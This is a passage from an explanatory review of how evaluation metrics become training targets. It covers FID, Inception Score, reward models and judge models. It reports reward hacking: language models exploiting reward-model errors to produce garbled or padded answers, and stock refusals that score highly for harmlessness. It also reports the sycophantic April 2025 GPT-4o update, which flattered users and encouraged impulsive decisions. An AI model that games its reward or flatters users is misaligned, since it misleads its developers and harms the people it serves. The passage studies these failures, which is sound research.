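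Some alterations were simple, such as noise, blur and compression. Others came from 96 small neural networks that the team had trained with different mixtures of losses, including the VGG loss. About 134,500 of the judgements were about the output of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colourise pictures, or fill in missing video frames.

In a forced-choice test, people can decide for themselves which kind of similarity to attend to, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with a correct answer. People saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Methods that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

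In the main test, a metric's score was the share of judges who agreed with it. If four out of five judges prefer one patch, a metric that picks it gets 80%, whereas a judge agrees with the others only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time on average. A metric can therefore score higher than the human figures below.

| Measure | Agreement, all test sets | Agreement, real programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 63.2% | 60.3% |
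| SSIM | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| FSIM (another older metric) | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| Network with random settings | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| VGG | 67.0% | 62.6% |
| AlexNet (an older, smaller classifier) | 68.9% | 65.0% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet with learned weights) | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| People | 73.9% | 69.5% |

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) leaves the classifier unchanged and uses the human judgements only to learn a weight for each feature. Adjusting the whole network to fit the judgements brought VGG to 81.4% on the artificial distortions, close to the human 82.6%, but gave no improvement over learned weights on the output of real programs.

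The results support perceptual losses in general more than they support VGG, the network most people were using. On the output of real programs, VGG closed only a quarter of the gap between pixel distance and human judges, while LPIPS closed about half. For colouring, VGG agreed with people less often (60.2%) than pixel distance did (63.5%).

Even so, this is far better evidence than most metrics had when their role changed. IBM validated BLEU on five translation systems, while Zhang and colleagues used hundreds of kinds of distortion and tested the metric on programs whose output had not been used to fit it. They did not test whether LPIPS still agreed with human judgements after a network had been trained to minimise it. The judgements they collected were also of small patches, so they provide little evidence about whether a whole picture makes sense.

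Later work has cast doubt on the LPIPS paper's suggestion that features which are better for classification are also better for judging similarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites work in which the relation can be negative, so a developer who swaps a newer classifier into LPIPS would have to validate the metric again. The 2023 paper also proposes a metric that needs no deep network.

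### Likelihood and the quality of samples

LPIPS compares a picture with an original, so it cannot score a newly generated picture that has no original. Some image generators assign a probability to every possible picture, so researchers could score them by the likelihood they give to real pictures not used in training, much as perplexity scores a language model. But *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains that a model can have poor likelihood and great samples, or the reverse. For example, a program that stores its training pictures and shows them at random produces excellent-looking samples, yet it gives new pictures a very low probability.

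A little arithmetic illustrates the reverse case. Take a model that draws from an excellent generator 1% of the time and produces pure noise the other 99%. It gives any real picture at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent generator does, so

log₂ P(mixture) ≥ log₂ P(excellent) − log₂ 100 ≈ log₂ P(excellent) − 6.6

A colour picture 256 pixels square consists of 196,608 numbers. Spread over all of them, the loss of 6.6 bits is about 0.00003 bits per number, too little to notice in a table of results, even though 99 in 100 of the generated pictures are noise.

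An earlier study had found that models with better likelihood also fooled human observers more often. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* objects that every model in that study had been optimised for likelihood, and that the correlation might disappear among models trained for other objectives. Speech researchers had found the same limit when they compared n-gram models with other kinds.

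### The Inception Score

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into pictures and learns to fool a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. This training provides no likelihood and no common scale for comparing two GANs.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, first paid online workers to tell generated pictures from real ones. The results depended on how they set up the task, and workers got much better at spotting fakes once they received feedback on their mistakes. As an alternative, the team proposed a score based on Inception, another ImageNet classifier:

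Inception Score = exp( average over pictures x of Σ p(y|x) × ln[ p(y|x) / p(y) ] )

The sum runs over the classes y. The classifier gives class y the probability p(y|x) for picture x, and p(y) is the average of that probability over all the pictures. The score is high if each picture clearly belongs to one class and the whole set covers many classes. Suppose there are only two classes, and the classifier is 90% sure of "cat" for half the pictures and 90% sure of "dog" for the rest. The score is then about 1.44. Complete certainty would raise it to 2, and a generator that drew only cats would score 1.

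The formula closely resembles the training objective of CatGAN, an earlier model. Salimans and colleagues had less success training on such an objective, but they found it a good metric, and the formula became an evaluation standard.

"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" tested its Inception score against human judgment. Workers shown an equal mix of real and generated pictures sorted 78.7% of them correctly, but only 71.4% when the generated pictures were the 1% with the best scores. This suggests that the score does pick out more convincing pictures. But the workers were not very good at the task, since the researchers themselves sorted over 95% correctly, and the test only compared pictures from one model. The researchers relied on their own impressions to rank different models.

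The paper also warns against optimising the score directly, because this would produce adversarial examples, pictures that exploit the classifier's mistakes. It recommends the score only as a rough guide to models trained on some independent criterion. Two years later, *Fictitious GAN* (2018) used the score to measure visual quality, describing it as widely used and well correlated with human scoring.

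### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The Inception Score takes no account of real pictures, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, considered its main drawback. Their replacement, FID, runs 50,000 generated pictures and a set of real ones through Inception and records 2,048 activations for each, taken just before the network assigns classes. It then summarises each set by its mean and covariance (how much the features vary, and which of them vary together) and calculates

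FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C × C_w)^½ )

where m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated pictures, m_w and C_w are those for the real ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term is the squared distance between the average features. The second measures how far the two sets differ in the spread of their features and the correlations between them. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

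FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real pictures, and 4 and 1 in generated ones, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better. FID is zero whenever the means and covariances match, so two quite different sets of pictures could in principle have an FID of zero.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities in six ways: adding noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white specks, and replacing some portraits with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. They called FID consistent with human judgement, but nobody rated pictures in these tests. Raters were unnecessary because a portrait with more black rectangles is obviously worse. The experiment shows that FID detects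 crude damage to real photographs, but not whether it can rank two good generators. In the same paper, they already used FID to decide when to stop training.

### What later tests of FID found

Later studies found that FID agreed reasonably well with human judgements of quality, and it became the main measure for ranking image generators. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) investigated why FID sometimes disagreed with people. FID uses activations that are only one simple step away from Inception's class probabilities, and ImageNet has no class for people or faces. In generated portraits, FID was therefore most sensitive to areas outside the face, where Inception detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

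This makes it possible to lower FID without improving any pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues took portraits generated by StyleGAN2 and discarded some until Inception's top predicted classes had the same distribution as for real portraits. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11.3%. When they recalculated the distance with features from ResNet-50, also an ImageNet classifier, it fell by 8.5%. With features from CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, it fell by only 0.7%. A researcher who had used ResNet-50 to check the FID result would have wrongly concluded that the pictures were better. Translation metrics trained on the same ratings can mislead in the same way, because they can share the same errors.

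It can also happen by accident. FastGAN, with a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet, achieved an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people judged its pictures worse.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 metrics with human ratings for a wide range of generators. People rated images from diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, as the most realistic, but FID and other common metrics did not reflect this. The mismatch mattered because diffusion models had become competitive and were the models researchers most needed to compare. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues recommended using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels.

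### Training directly on the distance

Researchers had long considered FID impractical as a loss because a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step typically handles about a thousand at most. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* by keeping running averages of the mean and covariance over many recent steps and calculating each update to the generator from the current images alone. They used the method to further train generators that were already trained.

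The best FID was 0.72. Real ImageNet photographs from outside the training set score 1.68 rather than zero, because FID compares them with the training photographs and no two samples are identical. The lower score means that the generated pictures' average features fit the training set more closely than a fresh sample of photographs does, not that the pictures are more realistic than photographs. Several generators had scored below 1.68 before anyone trained on FID at this scale. By then, researchers had been developing new methods and judging them by FID for almost a decade.

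As a broader check, Yang and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance with six networks, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2. They divided each distance by the corresponding distance for real photographs and averaged the six ratios, so real photographs score 1. The table gives results for the largest versions of two generators, pMF and JiT.

| Pictures | FID | Six-network average |
|---|---|---|
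| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF, original | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF, trained on Inception distance | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF, trained on three networks' distances | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| JiT, original | 1.97 | 7.66 |
| JiT, trained on Inception distance | 0.72 | 10.18 |
| JiT, trained on three networks' distances | 0.75 | 2.65 |

Both generators reached the same FID after training on Inception alone, but the broader measure improved for pMF and got worse for JiT. JiT had a harder task, because the extra training also turned it from a many-step generator into a single-step one. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the JiT version trained on three networks made the same change and improved greatly.

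Training on three networks directly improves the six-network average, because those three are among the six. But the gain carried over to the three unused networks, whose average for pMF fell from 6.09 to 2.69. Yang and colleagues worried that they might only have found a broader metric to exploit, so they also asked seventeen people to choose between grids of nine pictures. Over 2,929 votes, the participants preferred the versions trained on three networks to the originals for all three families of generator tested, though they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's pictures. This is good evidence that training on Fréchet distances can improve pictures. The participants did not judge the versions trained on Inception alone.

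The same team also deliberately optimized the Inception-based scores, using a learning rate 100 times the usual rate. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and the six-network average rose to 50.66. Salimans and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure ten years earlier.

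In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the problem Fréchet hacking. In one experiment, they left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In another, they trained the smallest JiT on the Inception distance while also measuring the CLIP distance. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. Further training thus made an independent measure worse, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law, whereas Google's translation system had gained BLEU points without any visible benefit.

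Gao and colleagues address this by adding another network and repeatedly retraining it to find the remaining differences between generated and real pictures, much like the discriminator in a GAN. For the smallest JiT, this lowered the average measured with three networks not used in training from 8.45 to 6.03. They support the figures with sample pictures but no human ratings. Their independent measures are also Fréchet distances, so they cannot detect a flaw that leaves means and covariances unchanged. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026), by other researchers, reports that the Fréchet-distance loss works as an efficient final training stage for another one-step generator.

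## Reward-model scores: from training language models to grading them

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers build reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, traces the modern reward model to research on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Researchers soon used the scores for evaluation as well, to report results, check data and rank image generators. BLEU and FID had been in use for years before anyone studied closely what happened when developers optimised them, but researchers studied this much earlier for reward models because they were built to be optimised.

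### From choices to scores

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 64,800 such choices between summaries of posts on the website Reddit. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison. It gives every item a positive strength s and assumes that

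P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An item with a strength of 3 therefore beats an item with a strength of 1 three times out of four. A network can output negative numbers too, so developers treat its output r as the logarithm of the strength. Replacing s with e^r and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r_A gives

P(A beats B) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then fit the scores to the recorded human choices by maximum likelihood, as they fit language models to text. For one comparison the loss is

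loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_other)) ]

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.8 and summary B a score of 0.8. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B.

Only differences between scores from the same reward model matter, because adding 10 to every score would leave all its predictions unchanged. A score of 2 from one reward model therefore cannot be compared with a 2 from another, just as pretraining losses from different companies cannot be compared. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

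The formula also assumes that everyone judges quality on one shared scale. In practice, Stiennon's labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report only about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and the crowdworkers who supplied the choices. A reward model learns its labellers' mistakes along with their tastes. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

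### Keeping the model near its starting point

If nothing holds it back during reinforcement learning, the language model can drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are little better than guesses. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − β × ln[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained assigns to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the original model assigned to it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.

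In Stiennon's main runs, β was 0.05. If an answer has a reward of 2 and the model has become 1,000 times as likely to write it, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(1,000), or about 0.35, and the total is 1.65. An answer with a reward of 1.8 that has become only twice as likely has a penalty of about 0.03 and a higher total, 1.77.

The penalty also discourages the model from giving nearly the same answer every time. The smaller of Stiennon's two final models reached a KL divergence of 18. Although e^18 is about 66 million, over a summary of 40 tokens this means each token was on average only about 1.6 times as probable as before. Developers disagree about how much the penalty contributes. Bai and colleagues set it fifty times lower, at 0.001, and thought they might not need it.

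### Reward scores as results

Researchers began using reward scores as evidence almost at once. Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short and very long human-written reference summaries from their dataset, and they later checked that decision with the reward model they had built to train their summarizer. The removed summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average, which the team interpreted as being about 1.6 (e^0.5) times less likely to win a comparison. Strictly, 1.6 is the ratio of the odds, and a summary scoring 0.5 higher would win about 62% of the time.

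Bai and colleagues went further and called reward scores, win rates and Elo ratings conceptually "interchangeable". Elo ratings, which come from chess, express win rates on a scale where

Elo difference ≈ 174 × difference in reward score

The conversion follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it is only as accurate as the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues tested those predictions and found that a reward model trained only on choices about helpfulness very accurately predicted how often people would prefer one answer to another, while a model trained on choices about both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. They then used reward scores to show that their data had improved over the project, and to pick a typical sample to print from 17 candidates. However, the test covered answers like those in the training data, whereas reinforcement learning is meant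 to produce answers that score higher.

Developers also use the score to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. This is risky because the reward usually keeps rising throughout training, so picking the highest score tends to favour the latest checkpoint even if the answers have stopped improving.

Researchers came to use reward models to rank image generators publicly, averaging each generator's scores over a fixed list of prompts. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2, all from 2023, score a picture together with the prompt that produced it, and were trained on people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt. FID ignores the prompt and needs thousands of pictures, whereas these models can score a single picture on whether it looks good and matches the prompt.

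The same scores also serve as training signals. The ImageReward team published a method for training a generator directly on ImageReward, and a generator trained that way has an unfair advantage in an ImageReward ranking. Ranking with another preference model only partly solves this problem. PickScore and HPS v2 both started from versions of CLIP and learned from similar choices, so they probably share some errors, as translation metrics trained on the same ratings do.

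### Human preference as the reward rises

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained models with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared each model's summaries with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

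The most heavily optimised model, with a KL divergence of about 250, wrote its summaries in strange, misspelled English. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics included the words "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise". Nearly all the printed examples use the same few phrases, misspellings included, although they still convey roughly what each post was about. Anyone who read a few would have noticed the problem, but it could not be seen in the average reward.

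The same research provides some of the best evidence for reward models as metrics. It compared them with ROUGE, which, like BLEU, counts words and phrases shared with a reference text. On summaries from a model trained only on human examples, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time and the larger reward model about 70%. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to 50%, the rate expected by chance, and the reward model's to 62%. Labellers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on that second set, so the reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did.

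Stiennon and colleagues also used both metrics to select summaries. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post, kept the one that scored highest on a given metric, and had people judge the winners. Quality peaked with fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Cronbach and Meehl had proposed a similar test for coached pupils, but few metrics had undergone one before researchers relied on them.

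The reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time. The models trained on these scores learned to write longer summaries. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the larger trained model's summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time, so most of the improvement did not come from length.

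### Two reward models that come to disagree

Human judgements are expensive, so Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper check. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. The first provided the reward during reinforcement learning, while the second only scored the results. Their scores stayed close until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first gave higher average scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were less prone to this than small ones.

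This check probably underestimates the problem. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and covered answers from the same language models, so the two reward models would have shared many errors, and a language model could exploit those errors without making the reward models disagree. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this. When they had crowdworkers compare versions of the language model from different points in training, the Elo ratings rose considerably but did not match the reward model's predictions.

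They also saw over-optimisation make some early chatbots answer every remotely sensitive question in the same exaggerated way, for instance by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Such refusals and stock phrases were easy to learn and scored very high for harmlessness, while the helpfulness score was harder to raise.

Good answers are harder to rank than bad ones, which is part of the difficulty. The final reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of comparisons from the start of the project, but in only 67% of comparisons between answers from models already trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues responded by collecting new comparisons from the latest models roughly every week and retraining the reward model on them. In an experiment with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained on data that included these newer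 comparisons.

### Formulas for over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure the rise and fall precisely. This takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to collect from people, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They recorded which answer the gold model scored higher in each of 90,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

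They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks one of n answers, as in the re-ranking of translations. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

In these formulas α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers:

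KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β = 2.5, where the gold score is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. A distance of 2.5 means a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With more answers than that, the answer the proxy scores highest gets worse on average. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

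Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so tolerated more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

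The KL penalty let the language model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL distance from its starting point, but the gold score at that distance was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL distance than best-of-n does for the same gain, so a fixed KL limit would not be equally strict for both methods.

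Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because independent, bell-shaped noise in the proxies could not have caused it. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it when answers are far too long. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

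The gold standard was itself a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human choices for an earlier system, InstructGPT. No person judged the answers in these experiments. Later researchers have reused this setup, usually with a gold model much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the larger model stands in for human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

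But a large reward model and a small one may both overvalue confident or flattering answers. If the proxy and the gold model share such an error, the language model can exploit it and the gold score will rise without a real improvement. The formulas therefore cover only the mismatch between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name the mismatch between those labels and what people want, which the formulas omit, as the main limitation of their work. Stiennon's experiment with human labellers confirms that quality rises and then falls, but no comparable experiment confirms the values of α and β.

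### Benchmarks for reward models

As companies and universities released reward models for others to use, developers had to choose among them. The surest method is to train a language model with each candidate and have people judge the results, but that is slow and very expensive. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench, a quicker and cheaper test. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it ranks the better answer higher. The pairs cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some of the safety prompts should be refused, while others only look as if they should be.

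RewardBench 2 followed in 2025 with a harder task, in which a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model that gets 90% of pairs right would get about 73% of these sets right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), if its errors in comparing the good answer with each of the other three were independent.

Ranking accuracy is still the main way to evaluate reward models, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) observes, partly because it requires only human choices and no access to the true quality of an answer. A developer who relies on it assumes that a more accurate reward model will also produce a better language model. The paper introducing RewardBench said that this link needed more research.

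### Whether accuracy predicts a better language model

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested the assumption directly. They took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model wrote 16 answers. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the "chosen" answer, and another of the 16 became the "rejected" one. Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The table gives each trained model's rating on the site.

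| Reward model used for training | Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| No further training | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, all with strong benchmark results, brought no improvement. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 did better than the 20-billion-parameter version. The differences are modest, though, since a gap of 44 points between first and last means people would prefer the best model to the worst about 56% of the time.

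Among these nine, a higher RewardBench score was associated with a lower Arena rating. Frick and colleagues compared many alternative measures and found that the best predictor was accuracy on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score on its worst category of prompt was more informative than its average score, probably because a language model can exploit any weak spot during training.

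They also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 existing language models matched the ranking by human voters. This system-level correlation, the usual test for translation metrics, had almost no relation to how well the reward model worked in training. One possible reason is that a reward model can rank whole systems correctly from average differences in style, whereas training requires it to tell apart 16 answers from a single system.

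Nine reward models are too few for precise conclusions. If they are treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures afterwards inflates the correlation. The negative result for RewardBench has a similar weakness, because choosing only high scorers leaves a narrow range of scores, which makes correlations unstable. Frick and colleagues also used only one language model and one training method, DPO. It learns from a fixed set of answers, so it gives the language model less opportunity to exploit the reward model than reinforcement learning does.

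Other researchers have nevertheless reached similar conclusions. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found a weak correlation for existing benchmarks. They recommend that benchmarks use pairs of answers that differ in little except correctness, several comparisons for each prompt, and answers from many language models. The benchmarks that best predicted over-optimisation were worse at predicting some aspects of final performance, so the researchers advise against designing benchmarks solely to predict over-optimisation.

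Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a language model writes answers A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D, which is nonsense. Two reward models score the four answers as follows:

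| | D | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Reward model 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If C is the best answer and A the worst of the usual three, both reward models are perfectly accurate. But reward model 1 barely distinguishes between the answers that the language model actually writes. The variance of its scores over those answers is about 0.00007, compared with 0.17 for reward model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to

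variance^(−1/3)

The variances in the example differ by a factor of 2,500, so the minimum time is about 14 times as long with reward model 1. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can therefore produce a better language model within the same training budget. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy sometimes worked better than the true reward for this reason. Accuracy still matters, because a language model that learns quickly from wrong scores will pick up the wrong behavior. Some of the proofs apply only to a simplified kind of language model.

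The variance also depends on the language model. If another model often wrote nonsense like D, reward model 1 would separate its answers well and train it quickly. No fixed benchmark can account for this, since the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* adds that mistakes in the reward affect training in different ways and that some do no harm, whereas accuracy counts every mistake equally.

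### User feedback and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

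OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

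Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard offline tests, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

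The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on much the same feedback as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which of two answers users prefer. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both the test and the reward. The expert testers were the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent measure. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

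OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It is still uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company has not published a comparison of the update with and without the new reward.

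## Judge-model ratings: one grader for training and for evaluation

A judge model is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade or compare other models' outputs. It needs only written instructions, whereas a reward model has to learn its task from thousands of human choices. Researchers began using judges for training and evaluation at about the same time, in both cases because human raters are slow and expensive. By 2025 they were using the same kind of grading, and sometimes the same model, for both.

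### Model feedback in place of human labels

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. A reward model learns from these choices. Anthropic used the language model's choices to make its models less harmful, while people still supplied the choices about helpfulness.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply and then repeat the promising ones with human feedback. They created 13 simulated annotators by prompting several OpenAI models in different ways, and reversed a quarter of the choices used for training to imitate the inconsistency of real people. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

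The same 13 simulated annotators, without the reversed choices, also graded the finished models. They compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, and a model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won. The annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, while another person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. Dubois and colleagues ran the whole process twice, once with simulated feedback and grading and once with people in both roles. The two rankings of 11 systems had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the systems the researchers had trained themselves.

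That is good evidence for using the simulation to choose between training methods, but much weaker evidence that people will like a model trained on simulated feedback. The team tested that separately, and the table gives the win rates when people judged.

| Feedback used in training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (example answers only) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with added noise | 43% |
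| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Training on feedback from the simulated annotators raised the win rate from about 37% to 47% when those same annotators judged the answers, but did not raise it when people judged them. Training on feedback from the single GPT-4 prompt produced about half the improvement that human feedback did.

But the single prompt was also misleading about over-optimisation. When people supplied both the training feedback and the grades, the win rate rose and then fell as the team optimised harder. The win rate showed no sign of this over-optimisation when the single GPT-4 prompt did both jobs. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer than it could. Dubois and colleagues think the difference arises partly because people are less consistent than GPT-4, which makes a reward model trained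 on their choices less accurate.

### A judging run, step by step

For evaluation, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method and were the first to check it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A comparison of two models works as follows.

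1. Both models answer the question.
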